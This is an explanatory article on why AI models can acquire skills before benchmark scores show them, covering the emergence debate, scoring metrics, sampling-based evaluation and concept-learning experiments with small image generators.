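# Skills that AI models learn before benchmarks show them

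## What it means to have a skill that the score does not show

An AI model can learn much of a skill before its scores on tests of that skill rise. Developers usually track a model's progress by repeating the same test throughout training, and on some tests the score stays at zero or at the level of random guessing for much of training before it improves. Researchers have taken models from this flat period and graded their answers more leniently, examined their internal workings, or trained them a little further. In a number of cases, they found something relevant to the skill already there. They disagree about how much of the skill was present and whether it developed gradually or suddenly.

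### Training, loss and benchmarks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Large language models have billions of them. At each training step, a computer runs the network on a batch of examples, measures how wrong the outputs were, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Engineers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model from one moment of training that anyone with the file can test later.

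Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or, often, a digit), and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on that token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the next digit of a sum should be 7. If the model gives 7 a probability of 10%, its loss on the digit is 2.3. At 30% the loss is 1.2, and at 100% it is zero. During a training run, engineers watch the average loss over an enormous amount of text, so improvement in a single narrow skill hardly changes it.

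A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers and a rule for scoring responses. One common rule, exact match, gives a point for a completely correct answer and nothing otherwise. In the digit example, suppose the model raises the probability of the correct digit, 7, from 10% to 30%, but gives 8 a probability of 40%. If it writes the digit it rates most likely, it writes 8 and scores nothing, as it would have before, even though its loss has nearly halved.

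### Emergence across model sizes and within one run

Researchers use the word "emergence" for a rapid rise in performance after a long flat stretch, and they apply it to two different kinds of graph. In the older usage, each point is a separate model, and the horizontal axis is model size or training computation. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. One of its examples was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of training computation, until the version with 13 billion parameters, which did far better. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion. The paper's main point was that such jumps are unpredictable, since extending the line through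 the smaller models would not have revealed either one.

The same paper contains most of the doubts that people have since raised about it. The model size at which a skill appears can vary between model families. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance where the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on six of their emergent tasks and found that it improved with size even among models whose scores were close to chance. They suggested that exact-match scoring might be hiding small gains that add up. They did not think this fully explained the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Later critics went further and argued that emergence of this kind is an artefact of the metric.

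In the newer usage, the horizontal axis shows how far a single model has progressed in training. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition of emergence that applies to any axis, whether data, computation or parameters, then studies small networks as each one sees more data. It is easy to confuse the newer usage with the older one, which compares finished models of different sizes. That comparison doesn't show how any one model changed during training, and it doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of size, because larger models usually also get more training computation. Most of the evidence for hidden skills comes from single training runs, where researchers can use successive checkpoints to follow one network as it becomes capable.

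### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists faced this difficulty with people long before it arose with machines. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of the language. Performance includes false starts and changes of plan in mid-sentence. Linguists can observe only performance and have to infer competence from it.

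A bilingual person who takes a test only in English has no chance to show their Spanish. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to explain how a neural network could have an ability that a benchmark misses. Clinicians can miss a child's language skills in the same way. *Bilingual Language Development in Infancy* (Fibla, Kosie and colleagues, 2022) describes a child who hears English 30% of the time and Spanish 70%. A screening that counts only English words may flag this child as delayed, although a count across both languages would probably show a normal vocabulary. The paper also warns that a clinician who attributes every delay to bilingualism will miss the children who do have a language disorder.

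To show that something is masking a skill, researchers have to remove the suspected obstacle and test again, and the skill may or may not appear. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives an example of each result. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when psychologists used a puppet show instead of having them handle objects, the babies stared longer at things that floated unsupported. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, and their vocal tract might have been the obstacle, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Some failures do reflect a missing skill, as when a person who speaks only English cannot follow a sentence of Mandarin.

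Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models without relying on the word "knowledge". They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions. They complain that AI researchers mostly apply the distinction to good scores, doubting that these reflect real competence, while taking bad scores at face value. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that a good score may not reflect competence and that a bad score may not reflect a lack of it.

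The weak spot in this definition is that somebody has to decide what "ideal conditions" are. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) treats the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text as its competence, and its replies to prompts as its performance. That works well for grammar, where a researcher can check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied". The equivalent for a skill that takes several steps is harder to see. A more cautious approach is to describe a capability only together with the method of drawing it out (elicitation), by saying that a model can do a task when someone prompts it in a particular way, alters its internal activity in a particular way, or trains it on a particular number of further examples.

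### Three ways a skill can run ahead of its score

Long multiplication shows how a score can miss a skill, because its steps are easy to see. To multiply 983 by 43, a pupil can split the numbers into 900 + 80 + 3 and 40 + 3, work out six small products, put the right number of zeros on each, and add them up to get 42,269, but the teacher marks only that final answer.

Exact-match scoring can hide progress because an answer with one wrong digit gets the same zero as one that is entirely wrong. This can happen with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) tracked the loss on each digit while a network trained on products eight digits long. The network learned the first two digits and the last one almost at once, and one more later, but it never learned the middle four. A model that gets four digits right and guesses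 the other four at random will produce a perfect answer about once in ten thousand tries, so its exact-match score is close to zero even though it has learned half the digits. The middle digits are hard because each depends on many pairs of input digits and on what carries over from other columns. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites earlier work in which the part of the loss tied to carrying was the last to settle.

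A model can have a skill that ordinary prompts don't reliably bring out. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained models on multiplication problems, some with the full working and others with only the answer. The models then gave a mix of long responses, which were correct, and short ones, which were random guesses. In some of these experiments, only a tenth or a quarter of the examples included the working, and accuracy was close to zero when the model always chose its most likely continuation. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, then raised accuracy to 100%. Image generators can also have hidden skills. Directly changing the network's internal activity can produce the right picture earlier in training than an ordinary request does.

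A model can learn parts of a task before it can do the whole task. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports a network of about 10.6 million parameters that scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication. Its written working contained correct products of individual digits, followed by the right number of zeros. It failed mostly on the final line, where the format required it to add up to nine numbers at once, although it could add two numbers almost perfectly.

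All three pupils score zero, but different tests can tell them apart. If a finer marking scheme shows the same answers improving from one checkpoint to the next, the original scoring was too coarse to show progress. If the same weights produce complete, correct products when someone asks for the working or samples many answers instead of one, the model had the ability but the ordinary prompt didn't elicit it. If neither method produces a correct product but the model does well on separate tests of the small products and the zeros, it has the component skills but not the whole skill.

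Real cases overlap more than this suggests. The network with the missing middle digits could equally count as one that has learned parts. It also shows how partial credit can mislead. The network got half the digits right but was not halfway to learning the task, because its loss on the middle digits levelled off and stayed there, and a larger network did no better.

### Revealed or supplied, gradual or sudden

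Any attempt to uncover a hidden skill may end up supplying part of it. Suppose an experimenter changes the format so that the small network that cannot add nine numbers can keep a running total, adding two numbers at a time, and its products then come out right. The experimenter may have revealed an ability to multiply, or may have supplied the one thing the network lacked, a way to organise the final sum. Further training makes it even harder to distinguish revealing a skill from supplying it, because training is how models acquire skills in the first place. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) calls this the distinction between teaching and elicitation and tries to define it formally.

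The hardest setting in the multiplication experiments used seven-digit numbers and showed working in only a tenth of the examples. The model never learned from the long examples in any of three attempts, and the later reinforcement learning failed because there were no correct answers to reward. In the successful runs, the model also scored near zero under ordinary questioning before reinforcement learning, but it already gave some correct answers that could be rewarded. "Revealed" is therefore a fair description of those runs, though the paper calls the ability "almost absent" before reinforcement learning because it judges by the model's most likely answer.

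A test can also reveal a real skill that differs slightly from the one in question. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, sent researchers posing as customers to 201 children working in markets in Kolkata. Within two tries, 95% to 98% of the children got each transaction right, usually in their heads. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a standard school test. Unfamiliar notation does not explain the gap, because just 3% solved similar division problems that the researchers read aloud. The children seem to have relied on methods suited to the trade; MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills at work* gives the example of turning 43 × 11 into 43 × 10 plus another 43. The school test plainly missed their skill at market arithmetic, but it is much less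 clear whether it missed an ability to do school arithmetic.

Changing the marking scheme can also mislead, because the new score can be smooth without tracking a model's progress towards being able to add. Lubana and colleagues consider a model adding 10 and 11, with credit based on how far each digit is from the correct one. The answers 22 and 11 earn the same mark, though 22 is off by one and 11 is off by ten.

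Whether a skill seems to form gradually or suddenly depends heavily on the measure plotted. Exact match on the eight-digit products would be a flat line. The loss on single digits shows some quick drops and some plateaus, and the average over all eight digits would fall more gradually than any of the individual drops. Wei and colleagues found that task loss improved steadily while scores stayed near chance, whereas Lubana and colleagues point to performance that rises sharply while the overall training loss barely changes. Both can be true of one model, because the overall loss averages over everything in the training data and the task loss covers only the answers to the task. The spacing of the checkpoints also matters, because ten evenly spaced checkpoints are too few to distinguish a jump from a climb that took a tenth of the run.

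## Scoring the same answers more finely

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported cases of emergence across model sizes come from the scoring rule and not from a sudden change in the models. They said that the chance of getting a single token right improves gradually with model size, but that under the usual scoring rules, scores stay flat for a long stretch and then jump. The same arithmetic applies to successive checkpoints of one model.

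### From single tokens to whole answers

Suppose a correct answer is *L* tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability *p*. If the tokens are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*ᴸ. Counting correct tokens instead gives *L* × *p* on average. For an answer of ten tokens, the two measures come apart like this:

| Probability of getting each token right | Average number of tokens right | Probability of getting the whole answer right |
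|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

On a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 adds three correct tokens but only 11 percentage points of exact match, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds one and a half tokens and 49 points.

As the models in a family grow, their average loss usually falls smoothly. The loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so *p* rises smoothly as the loss falls. Exact match then rises smoothly too, but its early values are too close to zero to see on an ordinary graph.

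The formula is an approximation, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. The exact probability that a model will write the correct answer to a single question comes from multiplying the probabilities it gives to each correct token, with the earlier correct tokens already in place. The formula is inexact because it uses one average *p* for every token and every question. If a network always gets four of the eight digits of a product right and guesses the rest, its average accuracy per digit is 55%, so the formula predicts a perfect answer 0.8% of the time, when the true rate is 0.01%. Errors that cluster on particular questions make the formula's prediction too low. A model that gets half the questions entirely right, and every token wrong on the others, has an average *p* of 0.5 but an exact-match score of 50%.

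### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump with model size. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to reach the correct answer. By this measure, performance improved much more gradually with size. They also generated more test questions to measure very low accuracies, and found that even the smallest model beat chance under exact match.

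*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), objects that this last graph has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look mild. The rise is steep, but *p*ᴸ predicts a steep rise, so it does not count against the explanation. A bigger problem is that the graph covers only four models. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the second largest, and the graph has no data between those two sizes.

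Schaeffer and colleagues then ran a broader test on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. At most five of its 39 preferred scoring rules showed signs of emergence. Two rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that Jason Wei had compiled by hand. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model rates the correct option highest. If the jumps came from the tasks themselves, they should also appear under other reasonable rules. The 92% would be less striking, though, if those two rules also score most of the tasks. Berti and colleagues add that the test for emergence was strict. It divided the total range of scores by the typical step between neighbouring models, and only a result above 100 counted as a sign of emergence. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5.

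The researchers could rescore LaMDA's answers because its outputs were public. When they replaced the multiple-choice grade metric with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer, the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in this comparison.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell steadily as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs with an error below a fixed cut-off, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar effect from image classifiers by giving credit only when a network labelled several images in a row correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not which jumps in language models arose that way. The researchers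 say only that some earlier claims look like mirages, and they accept that language models may have emergent abilities.

### Which wrong answers deserve credit

Token edit distance is a questionable measure of arithmetic because it ignores how far an answer is from the right number. When the right answer is 21, it gives 22 and 11 equal credit, so the objection that Lubana and colleagues raise applies to it. Berti and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

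Closeness may not be the right standard either. A pupil who adds column by column and makes a mistake in the thousands column has done most of the procedure correctly, while a pupil who estimates may get close to the answer without doing any of it. Which error shows more progress depends on the method the network is learning, which may not be clear from its answers alone.

The log-probability of the correct answer avoids this problem, because it gives no credit for either 22 or 11. But it can improve for reasons that have little to do with the skill. For example, a model that spreads its guesses evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 on the correct digit. If it learns that a digit always comes next, and guesses evenly among the ten digits, the loss drops to 2.3, even though the model has learned nothing about addition.

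### Multiple choice and the wrong options

Comparing only the listed options removes credit of that kind, but it makes the score depend on the probabilities of the wrong options too. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied the effect on scores across twelve benchmarks and five families of models in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They started with the log-probability of the correct option among everything the model could write. Then they kept only the listed options and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. Finally, they gave a point if the correct option had the highest probability.

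ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions. For about 90% of them, the log-probability score had a correlation above 0.75 with the amount of training computation across a family of models. After the rescaling, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and converting the scores to accuracy weakened the correlations further.

If a model gives the correct option on a four-choice question a probability of 40%, it answers correctly when the other three have 20% each, but incorrectly when one of them has 50%. Raising the probability of the correct option may not change a wrong answer, either. For example, training might raise the correct option from 1% to 10% and a wrong option from 2% to 20%, while the other two stay near zero. The loss on the correct option halves, from 4.6 to 2.3, but its share of the probability among the four options is still one third, and the model still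 picks the wrong one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together with more computation, though by widely varying amounts.

The Brier score barely helped, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. It had smoothed LaMDA's curves in 2023, but a smooth curve can still be hard to predict, and here the Brier score did not restore the link between performance and computation.

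A flat average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions in many subjects. They scored the models by the probability of the correct option relative to the others and sorted the questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions got worse before it improved, while performance on the easiest questions improved, got worse and then improved again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until both turned upwards. On one hard question, about where heat "doesn't flow from", smaller models tended to favour answers that would be right without the "doesn't". Wu and Lo judged difficulty by how the smaller models did, so their sorting method itself produces some of the divergence between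 easy and hard questions. Even so, the heat example shows how a model can get worse on a question because it has learned something relevant to it.

### How little a zero shows

A score of zero is also an estimate from a limited number of tries. If a model's true success rate is *q*, the probability that it fails all *n* independent tries is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 200 tries with no successes, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1.5%. After 10,000 tries with none, the limit is about 0.03%.

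These low limits on whole-answer accuracy can correspond to much higher accuracy on single tokens. For ten-digit answers, *p*ᴸ reaches 1.5% when the model gets each digit right 66% of the time. A model could therefore be far better than chance on every digit and still plausibly score 0 out of 200. Even a score of 0 out of 10,000 is compatible with 44% accuracy per digit, compared with 10% for guessing.

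*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) collected problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts, to serve as a set with a 0% success rate. When the model made another 128 attempts at each problem, it solved about 19% of them at least once. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), which studies words that language models fail to produce, uses 20 random samples per word and notes that 20 failures are still consistent with a success rate as high as about 14%.

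The obvious remedy is to sample more answers. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method in which a model keeps answering a question until it has given a set number of correct answers, usually one or two. The estimated success rate is the number of correct answers divided by the number of attempts. The researchers capped attempts at around 100,000. They sampled answers instead of calculating the probability of one correct answer because many tasks, such as writing a program, have many correct answers.

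Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and tested them on programming problems, questions about dates, and a game of guessing films from emojis. Some of the small models' success rates were around one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero, but these rates rose steadily with model size. They fitted curves to the smaller models' results to predict the largest model's performance, using the loss on reference answers to help with the hardest questions. They predicted a success rate of 5.987% on one set of programming results, and the actual rate was 5.990%. The close match was partly luck, because the method's three other predictions missed by 2% to 19% of the true value.

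Finer measurement did not make every curve follow the expected formula. Hu and colleagues also tested models on eight tasks in which they had to pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five tasks, performance rose smoothly, but the improvement sped up more than the formula allows. The curves for the other three had missing points because some of the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts per question.

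The number of attempts can also change the shape of the curve. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, on mathematics problems and counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was right. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time in one attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred. With one attempt per problem, the fitted curve for school word problems levelled off far below a perfect score as computation grew. That ceiling disappeared and the curve became steeper when the models had a hundred or more attempts.

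A success rate above zero is evidence of skill only if it beats guessing. A model that writes two random digits will produce 21 about once in a hundred tries. For this reason, Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "it". They also do not recommend PassUntil for multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four options scores 25%.

Whether such rare successes amount to an ability depends partly on the use. A success rate of 0.1% is useful when a computer can check a thousand programs and pick out the one that works, but not when someone asks once and cannot check the reply. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, counts a skill as acquired only when accuracy reaches 50%, because in small networks the log-probability passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier, when accuracy was typically no higher than 15%.

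### Jumps that survive finer scoring

Some jumps remain even under continuous measures that give partial credit. Berti and colleagues list several from the original work on emergence, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation. The translation example is weaker evidence than it seems. BLEU, the usual translation score, looks for matching runs of up to four words and can be zero when no run of four matches. In simulations from the 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, a small change in the error rate could cause a large change in BLEU.

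*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve sharply once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. This is good evidence that the use of accuracy as the measure does not fully explain the sharp improvement. It is weaker evidence that the models learned suddenly, because the results are plotted against loss, not time. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a sharp bend in the plot can correspond to a long stretch of training. Wu and Lo plotted their continuous score against training computation and still found sharp rises on MMLU and arithmetic, but a smooth one on a set of Persian questions.

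Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that partly supports both sides. They trained hundreds of small transformers of different sizes on addition. Among networks of the same size, they changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They then tested the networks on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, some networks had learned to handle longer numbers and others had not, with a clear split between the two groups. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose fairly gradually. A graph with one network per size can therefore show a jump or a steady climb, depending on which group each network falls into.

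They found a similar split in a language model with 500 million parameters. They reset its last layers in 80 different ways and trained each copy further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near 0% and others at least 25%, and the loss also fell into two clusters. But random guessing would score 25%, and the two groups differed mostly in whether a copy had learned to reply with a valid option, so we can't infer much from this jump about knowledge of the exam's subjects.

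Other recent papers look within single training runs. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compared the log-probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence. For most of the grammar rules it tested, the gap widened over the same stretch of training in which accuracy rose, so the finer score did not reveal improvement long before accuracy did. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports abrupt swings in performance on a specially designed set of tests, and the swings persisted when the score was the difference between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers. Performance on ten common datasets stayed stable. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found simultaneous jumps in several continuous statistics, including word length and vocabulary, but these describe the text a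 model writes rather than its success at any task.

Recent evidence also supports gradual improvement. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analyzed more than 5,000 models from public leaderboards and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. However, pooling so many models could hide a jump if it happens at a different size in each family. Averaging over examples can also hide jumps within a single model. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) separated the overall loss into the losses on groups of similar examples and found sudden improvements that the smooth total had hidden.

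*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which of the others reflect a real change in how a network works. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that no performance curve, smooth or sharp, can establish whether such a change has occurred, and that researchers have to find the mechanism inside the network that produces the behaviour. Berti and colleagues largely adopt this position.

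## Tracking an image generator through concept space

Researchers can more easily tell what a network has learned when they made the training data and know exactly what there is to learn from it. Park and colleagues trained small image generators on drawings of coloured circles, left out one combination of colour and size, and tracked what the networks drew when prompted for the missing combination. On an ordinary test, the networks would have failed for a long time, but their wrong drawings changed in a regular way during training. The researchers argue that this shows the ability forms suddenly, before the right picture appears.

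### Concept space, capability and concept signal

The framework treats each image as the output of a program that takes a list of numbers *z*, such as the colour and size of a circle, and draws the image *G*(*z*). Each number in the list is a concept, and concept space is the set of all the lists the program can take, with one axis for each concept. Moving along the colour axis can turn a red circle blue without changing its size. The framework requires the concepts to vary independently. It also requires every list to give a different image, so that someone could in principle work out the numbers from the image.

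Park and colleagues say that a model has the capability to alter a concept if it can start from any class in its training data and produce the class that differs only in that concept. For example, a model that has seen small red circles has the capability to alter colour only if it can also draw small blue circles, even if it has never seen one. The definition doesn't specify how to get the model to do this, so a model that succeeds only when someone changes its internal activity still counts. Whether researchers find that a model has a capability can therefore depend on which methods they try.

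Concept signal is how strongly the image changes when one concept changes. The signal for concept *i* is σᵢ = |∂*G*(*z*)/∂*z*ᵢ|, the size of the derivative of the image *G*(*z*) with respect to that concept. Suppose the colour axis runs from 0 for red to 1 for blue. In a version of the data with a strong colour signal, the average red is (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) in amounts of red, green and blue light, and the average blue is (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). In a weak version they are (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), so a network that draws the wrong colour is off by only a quarter as much in each pixel. Because the loss is a squared error, the mistake adds only about a sixteenth as much loss, and training does less to correct it.

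### Circles on a map

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a process that gradually turns real images into noise, and the model learns to reverse this process one step at a time. A conditional diffusion model also receives a description of the image it should make, so the same noise can become a red circle or a blue one. Commercial image generators receive this description as text. The networks in this experiment received only numbers for the circle's colour and size, and "prompt" here means those numbers.

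Park and colleagues used a kind of diffusion model that learns how quickly to add noise, introduced in *Variational Diffusion Models* (2021). Each image was 32 by 32 pixels, with the circle in a random position. The training data had 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles. The researchers kept small blue circles, the out-of-distribution class, for testing. Each network trained for 20,000 steps, which took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so the researchers could repeat the experiment with many levels of contrast and several random seeds.

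To grade the drawings, they trained a separate network to recognise colour and size, and it made no mistakes on new images from the drawing program. They then asked the generator for small blue circles at successive points in training and averaged the classifier's probabilities for "blue" and "small" over 32 samples and five runs. The two averages give a position on a map:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
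| **Small** | top left, in training | top right, never in training |
| **Large** | bottom left, in training | bottom right, in training |

As training goes on, the position traces a path. Because each position is an average, a point halfway between red and blue can mean either that the classifier rates every circle about equally likely to be red or blue, or that half the circles are clearly red and half clearly blue.

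The researchers defined the speed of learning as one divided by the number of steps a network needed to reach 80% accuracy on the unseen class, small blue circles. Networks learned colour faster when red and blue contrasted more, and learned size faster when large and small differed more. This speed measures how soon a network can use a concept in a new combination. The network may have drawn the familiar red and blue circles correctly long before.

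### From the wrong circle to the right one

In the setting that Park and colleagues studied most closely, the colour signal was fairly weak, so size affected the loss more than colour did. Early in training, a network asked for a small blue circle draws small red ones, and its path on the map moves toward the top left corner. The researchers call this concept memorization: when asked for an unseen combination, the network produces something close to a class it has seen. The concept with the strongest signal, meaning the one that changes the pixels most, determines which class. When the researchers made the colour signal stronger than the size signal, the same request first produced large blue circles.

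At around step 6,000, the path turned sharply towards the top right corner as the circles stayed small and became bluer. In some runs, nearly all the drawings were correct after about 8,000 steps, while other runs with the same settings never reached that accuracy. If one signal was much stronger than the other, the path went further towards the wrong corner and the network took longer to draw the correct circle. Anyone who stopped training before the turn would have concluded that the network could only reproduce combinations it had seen.

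The loss curve does not show the turn, which is not very surprising, because the researchers computed both training and validation loss on the three familiar classes, and a network can improve on small blue circles without improving on those. The accuracy curve for small blue circles does not show it either. Like exact match, accuracy counts a half-right answer as wrong, so a small red circle scores no better than a large red one. Plotting size and color separately shows that the size is already right.

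The map has no time axis, so a sharp turn on it doesn't necessarily mean that the network changed suddenly. Suppose a network learned size in the first 5,000 steps and then learned colour very slowly over the next 15,000. Its path would still go up and then turn sharply right. The corner shows that the network learned one concept after the other, but not how quickly it learned either. Judging by the step counts, the move from red to blue in the successful runs took roughly 2,000 steps, or a tenth of training, which is fairly quick. A different experiment provides stronger evidence for a sudden change. By intervening directly in the network, the researchers could get small blue circles from about the time of the turn.

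The way images are encoded can also affect how abrupt the learning looks. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, trained diffusion models on simple shapes using two tokenizers, separate networks that first compress the images. With either tokenizer, the models could draw unseen combinations by the end of training. Progress was gradual when the tokenizer used continuous values and more abrupt when it used a fixed set of codes.

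### A curve with a moving target

Park and colleagues also wrote down a small set of equations that produces similar paths. In these equations, the network's position on the map moves towards a target, and the target itself moves from the wrong class to the right one:

*d*(*t*) = wrong + (right − wrong) × 1 / (1 + e^−(*t* − *T*))

Here *t* is time, *T* is the time at which the network learns the weaker concept, and the fraction is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It equals 0.12 at *T* − 2, 0.5 at *T*, and 0.88 at *T* + 2.

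For a small blue circle when size has the stronger signal, the target for size is 1 (small) from the beginning. The target for colour starts at 0 (red) and switches to 1 (blue). The position then follows two rules:

- rate of change of size = *a* × (1 − size)
- rate of change of colour = (*d*(*t*) − colour) / *a*

The number *a* depends on the difference between the two concept signals. When it is above 1, size adjusts quickly and colour slowly. The position therefore goes up to the small red corner, stays near it until the target switches, and then moves right. (The published formula gives the moving target to the concept with the stronger signal, which contradicts the paper's own description of the targets. The version here follows the description.)

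The simulated paths look much like the measured ones, but the equations only describe the turn. The researchers put in the wrong target, the right target and the time of the switch by hand after seeing what the networks did, so the path has to bend. The equations cannot predict when the turn will come on new data. They also don't show that the turn is sudden, because the logistic function is smooth and how steep it looks depends on the unit of time. Nor do they explain why a network goes to the wrong class first. Yang, Park and colleagues (2025) later studied that question in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, using a simplified model that they could analyse mathematically.

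### Missing labels and the yellow strawberry

Captions on real pictures are incomplete, unlike the numbers that describe each circle. People rarely write "red strawberry", because most strawberries are red, so a model that learns from captions may treat redness as part of what "strawberry" means. When Park and colleagues asked an image generator for a yellow strawberry, it drew a red one.

The researchers recreated the problem with shapes. The training data had 1,000 images each of red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and the test was to draw a blue triangle. They removed the colour from the descriptions of some percentage of the red triangles. The descriptions at test time were always complete.

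The network needed more steps to reach 80% accuracy on blue triangles when more of the red triangles lacked colour labels. With no labels missing, its final pictures showed a blue triangle. As the percentage of missing labels rose, the triangle became purple, and when no red triangle had a colour label, it came out red even though the request was for a blue one.

The missing labels made the difference between success and failure, since blue triangles were absent from the training data in every version. The strawberry example cannot show this, because yellow strawberries are probably rare in both the training pictures and their captions.

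Another equation describes the drift in colour. If α is the percentage of missing labels, the target on the colour axis is 1 − 0.01α, which gives blue at 0%, a point halfway to red at 50%, and red at 100%. This linear relationship is an assumption, and it ignores differences between networks. If every network settled at the halfway point when half the labels were missing, none would draw blue triangles, but after 2,000 steps, two of five runs drew them and three still failed.

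Ordinary captions omit some details and describe others only in broad categories. Farid and colleagues tested both faults. When they removed each label in the training data with a probability of only 10%, regardless of its concept or class, the models failed on several unseen combinations, even though the descriptions at test time were complete. Replacing exact values with broad categories, such as "red" for a particular hue, also made the results less reliable, and doing both had the worst effect.

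Newer image generators still have trouble with unusual colours. Butt, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested several on *GenColorBench*, which has more than 44,000 prompts and over 400 colours, and found that the models did worse on objects with a typical colour, such as fruit and vegetables. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026), every model scored lower on prompts that contradict how the world normally works than on ordinary ones. Rewording the names of objects and their properties helped, which fits the idea that learned associations get in the way. But these benchmarks test finished models, so they cannot separate the effects of incomplete captions and missing pictures.

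### Three concepts at once

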